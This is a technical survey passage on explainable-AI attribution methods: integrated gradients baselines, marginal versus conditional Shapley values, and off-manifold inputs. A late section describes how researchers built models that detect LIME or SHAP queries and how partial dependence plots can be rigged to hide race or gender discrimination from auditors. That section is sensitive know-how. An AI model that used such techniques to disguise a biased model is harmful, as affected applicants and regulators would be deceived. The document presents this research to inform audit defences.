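When an input differs from the baseline in several features at once, an explanation has to divide the total change in output among them. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves all features together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. The attribution of feature i is

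IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point in brackets moves from the baseline to the input. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into two factors: the feature's distance from its baseline value and the gradients accumulated along the line. The second factor is the average slope. If either factor is zero, the attribution is zero.

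The method avoids a weakness of ordinary gradients. Let f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at a baseline of 0. Between 0 and 2 the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the change in x gives an attribution of 2 × ½ = 1.

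The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, if the function is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. The loan decision fails this condition because it jumps from 0 to 1. Its slope is 0 on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients gives every feature an attribution of 0. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, applied the method to an output of this kind and got zero attributions for every input. Users have to apply integrated gradients to a score or a probability instead.

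In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over, say, 20 to 300 points on the line. If the attributions don't add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, the sum needs more points. Passing this check doesn't show that the baseline was sensible, because completeness holds for every baseline.

Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the change either. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two methods on f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input, where x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so x₁ gets the whole change of 1. The Shapley value instead changes one feature at a time and averages over both orders. In either order, the first change has no effect because the other feature is still 0, and the second adds 1, so each feature gets ½. They prove that the straight line is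 the only single path that always gives equal credit to features with equal roles and equal values, but they admit that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

### Dividing credit in a product

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the function f = ab to argue that integrated gradients is biased. The baseline is (2, 2), where the output is 4. They compare the inputs (3, 5) and (3, 100).

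For the first input, a rises from 2 to 3 while b rises from 2 to 5. The slope with respect to a is b, which averages 3.5 along the way, so a gets 1 × 3.5 = 3.5. The slope with respect to b is a, which averages 2.5, so b gets 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. The sum is 11, which equals the change in the output from 4 to 15. For the second input, b averages 51, so a gets 1 × 51 = 51 and b gets 98 × 2.5 = 245. These add up to 296, which equals the change in the output from 4 to 300.

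In both cases, a is 3 and its distance from the baseline is also 3, yet its credit rises from 3.5 to 51. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading because the two inputs differ only in b.

As with the gradients of x₁x₂, though, the effect of a really does depend on b. Changing a from 2 to 3 raises the output by 5 if b is 5 and by 100 if b is 100, so a method that gave a the same credit in both cases would be wrong about at least one of them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues are right that b alone explains the difference between the two inputs, but measuring that difference means using one of those inputs as the baseline. With (3, 5) as the baseline and (3, 100) as the input, integrated gradients attributes exactly 0 to a and the whole change of 285 to b.

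Their own measure averages over b, so the credit given to a does not depend on the value of b in a particular case. Suppose b averages 10 in the population and the values given to a by interventions average 2. The average causal effect of a = 3 is then 3 × 10 − 2 × 10 = 10. This correctly summarizes the population, but it matches neither the 5 nor the 100.

A simpler way to measure individual effects is to reset one feature at a time to its baseline value. The table compares the results for the input (3, 5), where the total change is 11.

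| Method | Credit to a | Credit to b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset one feature to 2, keep the other at its actual value | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Start from (2, 2) and set one feature to its actual value | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 | 7.5 | 11 |

Changing both features together adds 3 more to the output than the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Resetting features to the baseline one at a time counts these 3 units twice, and changing them one at a time from the baseline leaves the units out. Integrated gradients splits the units equally between the two features. Each number in the first two rows is the correct effect of a separate change, and such effects need not add up to the effect of changing both.

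Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this for five common methods, including integrated gradients and one-at-a-time resets to zero. The scores match the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't represent how features interact. In a test on a handwritten digit, they removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. Following the ranking from one-at-a-time resets changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. This happened because resets had identified the pixels that mattered most alone, while integrated gradients was better at identifying pixels that mattered together.

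The baseline also affects how the credit is divided between features. From (2, 2), b gets more than twice as much as a, but from (0, 0), both get 7.5. So changing the baseline can change the ranking of features, whereas changing the reference level for one feature's average effect can't change the ranking of that feature's values.

### Evidence from trained networks

Sturmfels and colleagues tested baselines in 2020 on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black image as the baseline, the black parts of a killer whale got no credit for the label "killer whale". A baseline of any other single colour causes the same problem for objects of that colour.

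They then considered four alternatives, each with a drawback. The image that differs most from the original still contains a lot of information about it, so it doesn't represent missing information. A blurred copy gives more credit to fine detail, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred. The other two, both random noise, will match some pixels by chance, and those pixels then get too little credit. Averaging over many random baselines reduces this problem, but someone still has to choose the distribution to draw them from.

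Medical images make the problem worse because darkness can be a sign of disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, studied pressure recordings of the oesophagus, where low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent. A baseline of zeros resembles the disease, which suppresses the attribution where it should be largest. They propose a baseline that gives no evidence for the disease, looks like a plausible medical image and stays close to the patient's own. They used two kinds of generative model, an autoencoder and a diffusion model, to create a healthy version of each image as its baseline.

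They measured what share of the attribution fell outside the area that annotations marked as diseased. Only the baseline differs between the rows.

| Baseline | Oesophagus recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred image | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Average over 50 training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Healthy version (autoencoder) | 72% | 88% | 61% |
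| Healthy version (diffusion model) | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The healthy versions did best overall, although a blurred image came close on chest X-rays. But most of the attribution fell outside the marked area in every case. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may use other parts of the image, so it's unclear how much should fall inside.

Integrated gradients must give 0 wherever the healthy version equals the original. If a classifier relied on a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays, and the healthy version kept the label, the explanation would not show this. A baseline of this kind is therefore better suited to locating the disease than to discovering that a classifier uses something else. These zeros can't account for the whole improvement, though, because the plain difference between each image and its healthy version did much worse, with 87 to 97 percent outside the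 marked area.

Outside medicine, the baseline can change an explanation completely. Stiller and colleagues studied neural operators, networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. One of their networks models fluid flow through a porous material from a map of its permeability. Zero permeability blocks the flow, so with a zero baseline, the output at a given point was attributed mainly to the area around that point. With the average permeability as the baseline, the attributions spread over the whole map. The median correlation between the two sets of attributions was −0.24, and for a second equation it was −0.02. Yet a standard measure of faithfulness hardly differed between the baselines, so a user relying on it would not have noticed the disagreement.

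Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, asked whether such choices matter to people who use explanations at work. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Of the eight versions of the Shapley value they compared, the one with a zero baseline did best on an automatic test that removes the most important features and measures how uncertain the model becomes. But the odds that participants called its explanations clear were 43 percent below average. Participants were more confident in their decisions when they saw explanations with the mean as the baseline than with no explanation. Neither baseline made their decisions measurably more accurate.

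### Whether dependence on the baseline is a defect

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Their example is f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. With baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, because only x₂ differs from the baseline. They recommend that anyone who publishes attributions state the baseline, as do Stiller and colleagues.

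An effect reported without its reference value is incomplete, like a height given without a starting level. A method whose answers never depended on the reference would be ignoring part of the question. The common complaint that attributions are "sensitive to the baseline" is justified mainly when a heatmap is shown without its baseline.

Even a clearly stated baseline is unhelpful if nobody has a use for the comparison. Few doctors, for example, want to know why a scan looks more like a tumour than random noise does. Some baselines also require the network to process inputs unlike anything in its training data, and stating the baseline doesn't make the network's responses to those inputs more informative.

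Disclosing the baseline also doesn't prevent someone from choosing it to get the answer they want. A lender who would rather talk about savings than income can compare the refused applicant with the boundary case that has savings of 30,000. The comparison would be accurate and disclosed, but the applicant wouldn't learn that an income just above 100,000 would also have been enough. A lender can guard against this by fixing the rule for choosing baselines before looking at individual cases, and by reporting when another reasonable baseline would change the main reason for a refusal.

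## The distribution of the other features during an intervention

Suppose a program predicts an investor's profit as f = x₁x₂, where x₁ is the number of shares held and x₂ is the change in the share price. Moving x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to x₂, so the average effect is the mean of x₂. For the same program, the average effect is +3 in data from a year when prices rose by 3 dollars on average, and −3 in data from a year when they fell by that much.

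The features that an intervention doesn't set take their values from the background distribution. Even after choosing a population, an analyst must decide which of its members to draw those values from. When the analyst enters an income of 75,000 in the loan program, the savings could come from all applicants or only from those who earn 75,000. Researchers have argued about this choice since 2019.

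### Two ways to fill in the other features

In marginal sampling, the analyst sets income to 75,000 in every row of the data, keeps each row's savings and averages the outputs, as for a partial dependence plot. Conditional sampling uses only the rows in which income is already 75,000. Many authors call the first method interventional and the second observational. The two methods give the same result if the features are independent, because income then provides no information about savings.

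If the features are correlated, the results can be far apart. Let f = x₁ − x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Among cases with a given x₁, the mean of x₂ is then 0.9x₁. The expected output is

- by conditioning: E[f | X₁ = x₁] = x₁ − 0.9x₁ = 0.1x₁
- by intervention: E[f | do(X₁ = x₁)] = x₁ − 0 = x₁

For x₁ = 2, average outputs of 0.2 and 2 are both correct. Cases that happen to have x₁ = 2 have an average output of 0.2, because their x₂ averages 1.8. If someone sets x₁ to 2 in every case, the average output is 2, because x₂ still averages 0.

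Marginal sampling needs only the existing rows. Conditional sampling is harder, because few rows, if any, will match a case exactly on several features. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, propose several ways to estimate the conditional distribution. An analyst can assume that the features jointly follow a normal distribution, or assume this only for the dependence between them. The analyst can also use the actual rows and give more weight to those that resemble the case. This works well when the analyst fixes only a few features, so Aas, Jullum and Løland also combine it with a normal distribution, which they use for larger sets.

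Marginal sampling keeps the correlations among the features that the analyst doesn't set. A variant that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call "joint-marginal" removes these correlations too, by drawing each of those features separately.

### The Shapley value

The dispute is mainly about Shapley values, whose calculation requires an average output for every set of features that an analyst could hold at their actual values. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In a model, the features are the players, and v(S) is the average output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the rest come from the background distribution. The Shapley value of feature i is

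φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is a weight, the share of all n! feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in average output from adding feature i to S. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set with one other feature and 1/3 for the set with both other features.

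Shapley values add up to the actual output minus the average output. Features that contribute equally to every set get equal values, and a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0 (the "dummy" property). When two games are added together, each feature's value is the sum of its values in the two games. No other way of dividing this difference among the features has all four properties.

This uniqueness is a large part of the method's appeal, but it holds only for a given v, and the model alone doesn't determine v. The earlier function f = x₁ − x₂ illustrates this at the input (2, 1).

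| | Conditional sampling | Marginal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| v(no features) | 0 | 0 |
| v(x₁) | 0.2 | 2 |
| v(x₂) | −0.1 | −1 |
| v(x₁ and x₂) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.65 | 2 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0.35 | −1 |

The conditional value of x₁, for example, is the average of 0.2 − 0 and 1 − (−0.1). In both columns the two values add up to the output of 1. The marginal value of x₂ is negative because the program subtracts x₂, and 1 is above the mean of x₂. Its conditional value is positive because x₂ is usually around 1.8 when x₁ = 2. Someone who knew only x₁ would therefore expect an output of 0.2, and learning that x₂ is 1 would raise that to 1.

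### Credit for a feature the program ignores

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known use of Shapley values for explaining models. It defined v(S) by conditional sampling. Because this is difficult to compute, its general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, assumes that features are independent and uses marginal sampling as an approximation. The definition and the software therefore gave different results whenever features were correlated. Aas and colleagues considered this a fault in the software and tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that marginal sampling, as used in the software, was correct and that the definition was wrong.

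Their argument applies Pearl's adjustment formula to the inputs. When inputs share causes outside the program, "back-door paths" connect an input with the output without representing the input's own effect. Every such path runs through the other inputs, so averaging over those inputs with their ordinary probabilities removes the confounding:

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = Σ f(x_S, other features) × P(other features)

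This is the marginal expectation. The conditional expectation would use P(other features | x_S) instead. Nobody needs to know or measure the shared causes, because the other inputs block every path.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that ignores one of its inputs. Let f = x₁, where x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x₂ always equals x₁. For the input (1, 1):

| | Conditional sampling | Marginal sampling |
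|---|---|---|
| v(no features) | ½ | ½ |
| v(x₁) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x₂) | 1 | ½ |
| v(x₁ and x₂) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | ¼ | ½ |
| Shapley value of x₂ | ¼ | 0 |

Conditional sampling gives half the credit to x₂, which the program never uses. For the input (0, 0), x₂ gets a value of −¼. This is consistent with the dummy property, which concerns v rather than f. Knowing x₂ changes v because x₂ reveals x₁, even though changing x₂ never changes f.

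*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes the same point and gives a realistic example. A linear model for diabetes used only 3 of its 10 variables, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other 7.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models. They simulated three correlated features 1,000 times, with one weight set to 0 and the others random, and then did the same with ten features and three weights set to 0. They also used real data from 10,299 smartphone records of people's daily activities, with 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained its output for a random record. In all these experiments, marginal Shapley values came closer to what the researchers treated as the correct answer, especially for features with a weight of 0.

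The experiments that favored marginal sampling used the feature's weight times its deviation from the mean as the correct answer. For a linear model, this is the marginal Shapley value, so marginal sampling was bound to be the most accurate, apart from sampling error. Aas and colleagues had already run the reverse test, treating the conditional values as correct. They simulated three equally correlated features and found that Kernel SHAP did worse than all their own methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Both sets of experiments show how much the marginal and conditional values differ, but neither can show which definition is right.

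The case for marginal sampling therefore depends on the derivation, which is sound if the question is how changing the program's inputs affects its output.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, adds an objection to conditional sampling. With two correlated features, the conditional Shapley value is the average of the answers from two causal stories, one in which x₁ influences x₂ and one in which x₂ influences x₁. For f = x₁ − x₂ at (2, 1), the first story gives x₁ a value of 0.2 and x₂ a value of 0.8. The second gives them 1.1 and −0.1. The averages are 0.65 and 0.35, as in the table. At most one of these stories can be true, and if a shared cause produces the correlation, neither is. (*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) lets an analyst who knows the real direction use only the orderings that fit it.)

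Rozenfeld concludes that conditional sampling treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it for correlated features. This is a good reason not to read a conditional Shapley value as a feature's effect. The objection is weaker when people use the value to measure how much information a feature carries.

### What conditional credit can reveal

Aas and colleagues want v(S) to represent what someone would predict if they knew only the features in S. The best prediction by squared error is the conditional average. A person who knows that an applicant earns 75,000 would not assume that the applicant has average savings.

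Conditional credit also matters for audits. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the disagreement over unused features the "indirect influence" debate in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Their example is redlining, in which a lender avoids certain neighbourhoods and so excludes people of a particular race without using race as a criterion. If a program receives postcodes but not race, the marginal credit for race must be 0, but the conditional credit can be larger because race helps predict the postcode and therefore the decision.

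Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, deliberately produced such a case. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the entry for sex. The new version made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 percent of the data, but its marginal credit for sex was zero. The conditional credit for sex was similar in both versions.

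This is possible because a program can use other entries that reveal a person's sex. A marginal credit of zero correctly shows that changing the sex entry alone would not change the output, but the program may still treat men and women differently. The influence measure of Datta and colleagues has the same limit because it detects whether a program uses an entry, but not whether other entries act as a proxy for it.

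Conditional credit doesn't prove that a program uses a proxy for a sensitive feature. Suppose a program considers only income, and men in the data earn more than women. Gender then gets conditional credit, but so does anything else correlated with income, perhaps including shoe size. The credit shows that gender and the decisions are connected. Whether the connection is unfair depends on why the program uses income and whether that use is justified.

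Frye and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether people had used LSD from whether they had used ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of these ten features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original model. They also proved that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its conditional values depend only on how well each feature predicts the outcome. The conditional values of a very good model therefore mainly describe the data.

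Frye and colleagues also tested both methods on a problem whose correct explanation did not come from a Shapley formula. They simulated cases with 20 features that normally moved together. In 1 percent of cases, the first five features moved the opposite way, and a detector identified these outliers perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if those five features received the five largest values. Marginal sampling got about a quarter of the explanations wrong when the data had little noise and two-thirds wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional sampling made far fewer errors. Outlier detectors are especially hard for marginal sampling to explain because it creates unusual combinations of features, which are exactly what the detectors respond to.

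### Features that duplicate one another

Kumar and colleagues accept that detecting proxies is useful but call the choice between the two methods a "catch-22". One problem with conditional sampling is that the answer depends on which features the analyst includes in the explanation, even when the program stays the same.

For example, let f = ab, where a and b are independent and have mean 0, and explain the output at a = b = 1. Knowing only one of them leaves the expected output at 0, and knowing both raises it to 1, so each gets an attribution of ½. Now add a third feature, c, which always equals b and which the program doesn't use. Since c gives the same information as b, learning a raises the expected output to 1 if either b or c is already known.

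| Feature | Conditional, without c | Conditional, with c | Marginal, with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ½ | 2/3 | ½ |
| b | ½ | 1/6 | ½ |
| c | – | 1/6 | 0 |

Adding a feature c that duplicates b raises the credit of a from 1/2 to 2/3 and reduces the combined credit of b and c to 1/3. Kumar and colleagues point out that b might be a sensitive feature and c a harmless one that happens to match it. Two auditors would then publish different figures for the same program if one included c and the other did not.

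Marginal sampling has the opposite weakness. If a programmer rewrites the program to use c in place of b, its output for every real case and the conditional values stay the same, but the marginal credit of ½ moves from b to c. So marginal values can differ between programs that no user could tell apart, which is how the penalty in the census experiment could remove the credit for sex.

### Choosing by purpose

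In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right method depends on the question. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit questions about how a particular program behaves, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit questions about the world that the data describe.

They tested the first half of this claim on records from LendingClub, a lending platform, using a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and then reset up to ten of them to their means, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. We would expect this mathematically, because the marginal value in such a model is the change in its score when a feature returns to its mean. The test also changes only the model's inputs, so it doesn't show how real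 applicants could improve their chances.

For the second half, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. Then they trained a lasso, a type of linear model that tends to select only one feature from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal value. If the lasso selects the wrong gene from a group, marginal sampling gives the right one no credit, but conditional sampling gives it some because it shares credit within the group.

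This sharing helps in choosing which genes to test in a laboratory, but it also gives credit to genes that have no effect and are only correlated with one that does. Chen and colleagues also found a simpler solution. They replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features, and marginal values did about as well as conditional values had for the lasso. Training the new model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation had taken six hours.

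In a third example, they used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people. Body-mass index was not an input, but it received conditional credit because it is correlated with the inputs. They suggest using such credit to find hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but add that an ordinary correlation analysis could do this too.

The two sides of the dispute were often answering different questions, so choosing the sampling method by purpose resolves much of it. An analyst needs marginal sampling to find out how an input affects a program's output, and conditional sampling to find out what a feature reveals about that output. Fairness audits can require both, since an auditor may need to know whether the program uses a person's sex and also whether its decisions correlate with sex through other features. *Explaining the Model and Feature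 Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a way to split the Shapley value so that one explanation covers both the model and the dependencies among its features.

### Where the dispute stands

Common software has moved towards marginal sampling. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use it by default. Researchers are still developing methods for conditional sampling. Gnasso's paper is about conditional values, but it describes the choice between the two methods as "not a settled matter" and treats them as estimates of different quantities.

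Gnasso shows the difference between marginal and conditional sampling with f = 2x₁ + x₃, where all features have variance 1 and an unused feature, x₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The Shapley values here divide up the variance of the output over all cases, which is 4 + 1 = 5. With marginal sampling, x₁ gets 4, x₂ gets 0 and x₃ gets 1. With conditional sampling, knowing x₂ alone removes 0.8² = 64 percent of the variance due to x₁, which is 2.56, but knowing x₂ in addition to x₁ removes nothing more. x₂ gets the average of 2.56 and 0, which is 1.28, and x₁ gets the remaining 2.72 of its 4.

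In 60 simulated datasets of 500 cases each, Gnasso's conditional method found x₂ to be significant every time, while a corresponding marginal method did so in only 5 percent. But the conditional method's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value in only 77 percent of the datasets for x₁ and 70 percent for x₂, so its estimates were less certain than they appeared. Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance for each group of strongly correlated features.

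*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives another reason not to rank strongly correlated features. It proves that if two such features have equal effects, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, and that conditional Shapley values don't prevent this. In its simulations, the rankings became stable only when the two effects differed enough, and the difference needed was the same for both types of Shapley value tested. According to the paper, this test covers one mode of the SHAP software and is not a definitive test of conditional values.

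In their survey, Sarpong and Commey write that the definition of v is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation, and they ask researchers to report it. Reporting only "SHAP" isn't enough, because the label has covered both definitions from the start.

People who use the explanations may not notice the difference. In the fraud-detection study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, neither marginal nor conditional explanations made participants' decisions measurably more accurate. Participants' odds of reporting higher confidence were 58 percent greater with conditional explanations than with no explanation, while marginal explanations had no clear effect.

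## Interventions that create inputs the model never sees

An insurer's model uses drivers' ages, the number of years they have held a licence, and other features to predict how often they will make claims. If an analyst sets age to 20 in every row to compute the interventional expectation, some rows will describe 20-year-olds who have held a licence for 40 years.

Marginal sampling is the right way to measure how a program responds to its inputs, but it creates unrealistic rows whenever features are related. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which nearly every altered row is impossible. A program receives x₁, x₂ and their product, x₃. If an analyst holds x₁ and x₂ at their actual values and draws x₃ from the data, x₃ will almost never equal x₁x₂. A method also creates unrealistic inputs when it combines pixels from different pictures, or deletes a word and leaves a sentence nobody would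 write.

Training does little to determine a model's output for such inputs. It adjusts the model to reduce errors on the training data, and an input that never occurs there contributes no errors. The output for an impossible input therefore depends mostly on other things, such as the type of model and the random numbers from which training started.

### Two models that agree on every real case

We can compare the earlier model, f = x₁, with a second model, g = x₂, on data where x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x₂ always equals x₁.

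| Input (x₁, x₂) | Share of real cases | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | half | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | half | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | none | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | none | 0 | 1 |

No test on real cases can distinguish the two models, but their interventional effects differ. Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the average output of f by 1 and does not change that of g. The same change to x₂ raises the average output by 1 for g and has no effect on it for f. This difference comes entirely from the last two rows of the table.

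The function x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂) gives many more models like these, one for each number c. They all equal x₁ in every real case, because x₁ and x₂ are equal there. The effect of x₁ is 1 + c and the effect of x₂ is −c, so with c = 100 they are 101 and −100. The data determine only the sum of the two effects, which is the effect of changing both features together.

Frye and colleagues state the general rule that if n features all depend on d underlying factors without noise, real cases satisfy n − d equations like x₁ − x₂ = 0. The left side of each equation is zero for every real case, so adding multiples of it to a model's inputs doesn't change the output for those cases. One such equation may let a programmer calculate a sensitive feature, such as a person's sex, from the others, so that the model makes the same decisions without using that feature as an input.

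Researchers draw opposite conclusions from examples like f and g. For those who want to know how a program works, the method has succeeded, because f does read the first entry and g the second. Kumar and colleagues reply that the explanation depends on properties of the model that have nothing to do with what it learned from its data. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, likewise argue that a model's behaviour on realistic inputs should be what mainly characterizes it. (The "manifold" is the region of possible inputs where real cases lie.)

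The objection is right only if the two features can never differ. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two thermometers in the same tank. If one breaks, f and g will give different outputs, and an engineer deciding which thermometer needs a spare should know which one the program uses. Similarly, an applicant might falsify one entry on a form and not the other. But if x₂ is a copy of x₁ that the software itself makes, the difference between f and g has no practical consequences. We can't tell from the model or the data which of these situations applies.

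Interventions don't always reveal the mechanism. They do for f and g because each applies one simple rule to all inputs. Suppose a program h returns x₁ if x₁ = x₂ and otherwise returns x₃, an independent coin flip. In real cases h always returns x₁, just as f does. But setting x₁ to 1 in every row makes x₁ and x₂ differ in half the rows, where h returns x₃. The average output is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. Setting x₁ to 0 gives ¼, so the effect of x₁ is ½ instead of 1. At the input (1, 1, 1), the marginal Shapley value of x₃ is 1/12, although x₃ never affects the output in real cases. These numbers are correct for h as a whole, but they mix the rule it applies to real inputs with one it applies only to inputs that never occur.

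Trained networks can give similarly odd results. Frye and colleagues trained one to predict whether an abalone, a kind of shellfish, was older than the median from eight features, including three lengths and four weights that are closely correlated. They averaged Shapley values over all cases to estimate how much each feature contributed to the model's accuracy. One feature had a large negative share under marginal sampling, as if the model would do better without it, but none did under conditional sampling. The negative share reflects how the network performs on combinations of measurements that no abalone has.

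### Making a discriminatory model look neutral

Someone can design a program like h to deceive an auditor. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated this with two popular explanation methods. LIME explains a decision by running the model on randomly altered copies of the case and fitting a simple linear model to the results. SHAP also runs the model on altered copies. Slack and colleagues observed that these copies are easy to distinguish from real cases. They therefore combined a discriminatory model with a harmless one and added a detector, which sends inputs that look real to the discriminatory model and inputs that look made up by an explanation method to the harmless one.

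They tested this on three datasets: 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS), 1,994 US communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The discriminatory models used only race in the first two and only gender in the third. The harmless model used one other feature. The table shows how often the attack moved the importance from the sensitive feature to the harmless feature, and how often the disguised model made the same decision as the discriminatory model.

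| Data | LIME misled | Decisions kept | SHAP misled | Decisions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

In one COMPAS case, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 before the attack to 0 after it, while its weight for the irrelevant feature went from 0 to 0.42.

SHAP was harder to fool. In the communities data, the attack on SHAP always succeeded, but it changed a quarter of the decisions because the detector misclassified real cases as altered. When the harmless model used two features instead of one, the attack removed race as the top-ranked feature in only 67 percent of COMPAS cases and 71 percent of communities. Slack and colleagues explain that Shapley values have to add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread the credit over several features. An attacker must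 also know which method the auditor will use, since models designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, showed how an attacker can manipulate partial dependence plots. These plots matter in practice because US insurance regulators expect insurers that use tree-based models to submit plots of how each feature relates to the prediction. Each point on a partial dependence curve is an average over altered rows, some plausible and some not. An attacker can leave the predictions for plausible rows alone and choose outputs for the others that bring the average to any desired level. Suppose half the rows for a certain age are implausible, predictions for the plausible ones average 0.4, and the attacker wants the curve to show 0.3. The attacker can then make the model output 0.2 for the implausible rows.

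Xin and colleagues used about 100,000 French car insurance records to flatten the curves for driver's age and vehicle value at the same time. In the COMPAS data, they flattened the curves for age and race. They report that the altered models kept almost all the original predictions. When the detector flags more rows as implausible, the curves are easier to control, but more real predictions change.

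The attack can work without strong correlations, because many weak ones together are enough to make altered rows recognizable. In a simulation with six features, each pair had a correlation of 0.3, which is hard to see in a scatter plot. The first five features each had a weight of 1 and the sixth had no effect. Xin and colleagues tried to flatten the first feature's curve and give the sixth feature's curve a slope of 2. The attack worked and preserved 92 percent of the predictions, though the curves were somewhat bent.

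An auditor has some defences. When Xin and colleagues plotted all the individual conditional expectation curves for the COMPAS data after the attack, the curves looked abnormal, but plotting only those for the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed the attack much less clearly. The outputs chosen for implausible rows can also be outside the permitted range, such as negative probabilities. The attack also assumes that the auditor can't read the code.

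These experiments involve deliberate deception, so they don't show how much explanations of ordinary models mislead. But an auditor can't assume that a company is honest, and Xin and colleagues advise against using partial dependence plots to show that a model is fair. Work on defending LIME and SHAP continues, for instance in *SHLIME* (2025).

### Using only realistic inputs

A method that avoids impossible inputs can't always give unused features no credit and still account for a model's output, as f and g show. If the method runs models only on real cases, it must give f and g the same explanation. If it also gives unused features no credit, it must give 0 to x₂ in f and 0 to x₁ in g. Both features would then get 0 in both models, which leaves the difference between an output of 1 and the average of ½ unexplained.

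Conditional sampling gives up the second property. Frye and colleagues developed two ways to do it for data with many features. The first trains a generative model to fill in missing features realistically, and analysts can reuse that model for any prediction model trained on the same data. The second trains a substitute model to predict the original model's output from whichever features are available. Each original model needs its own substitute, but the second method was more accurate on all four of their datasets and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. On handwritten digits, the mean squared error in predicting the model's output from partial images was 0.045 with marginal sampling, 0.026 with the generative model and 0.012 with the substitute.

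Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise. The analyst chooses a region Z that contains the realistic inputs, draws altered inputs as in marginal sampling, discards those outside Z and averages the outputs for the rest:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

Z might contain all inputs whose probability density is above a certain threshold, or all inputs that a trained classifier accepts as realistic. Changes to the model's outputs outside Z do not affect these values. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, among methods that average the model's outputs and are robust in this way, theirs uses the distribution closest to that of a true intervention.

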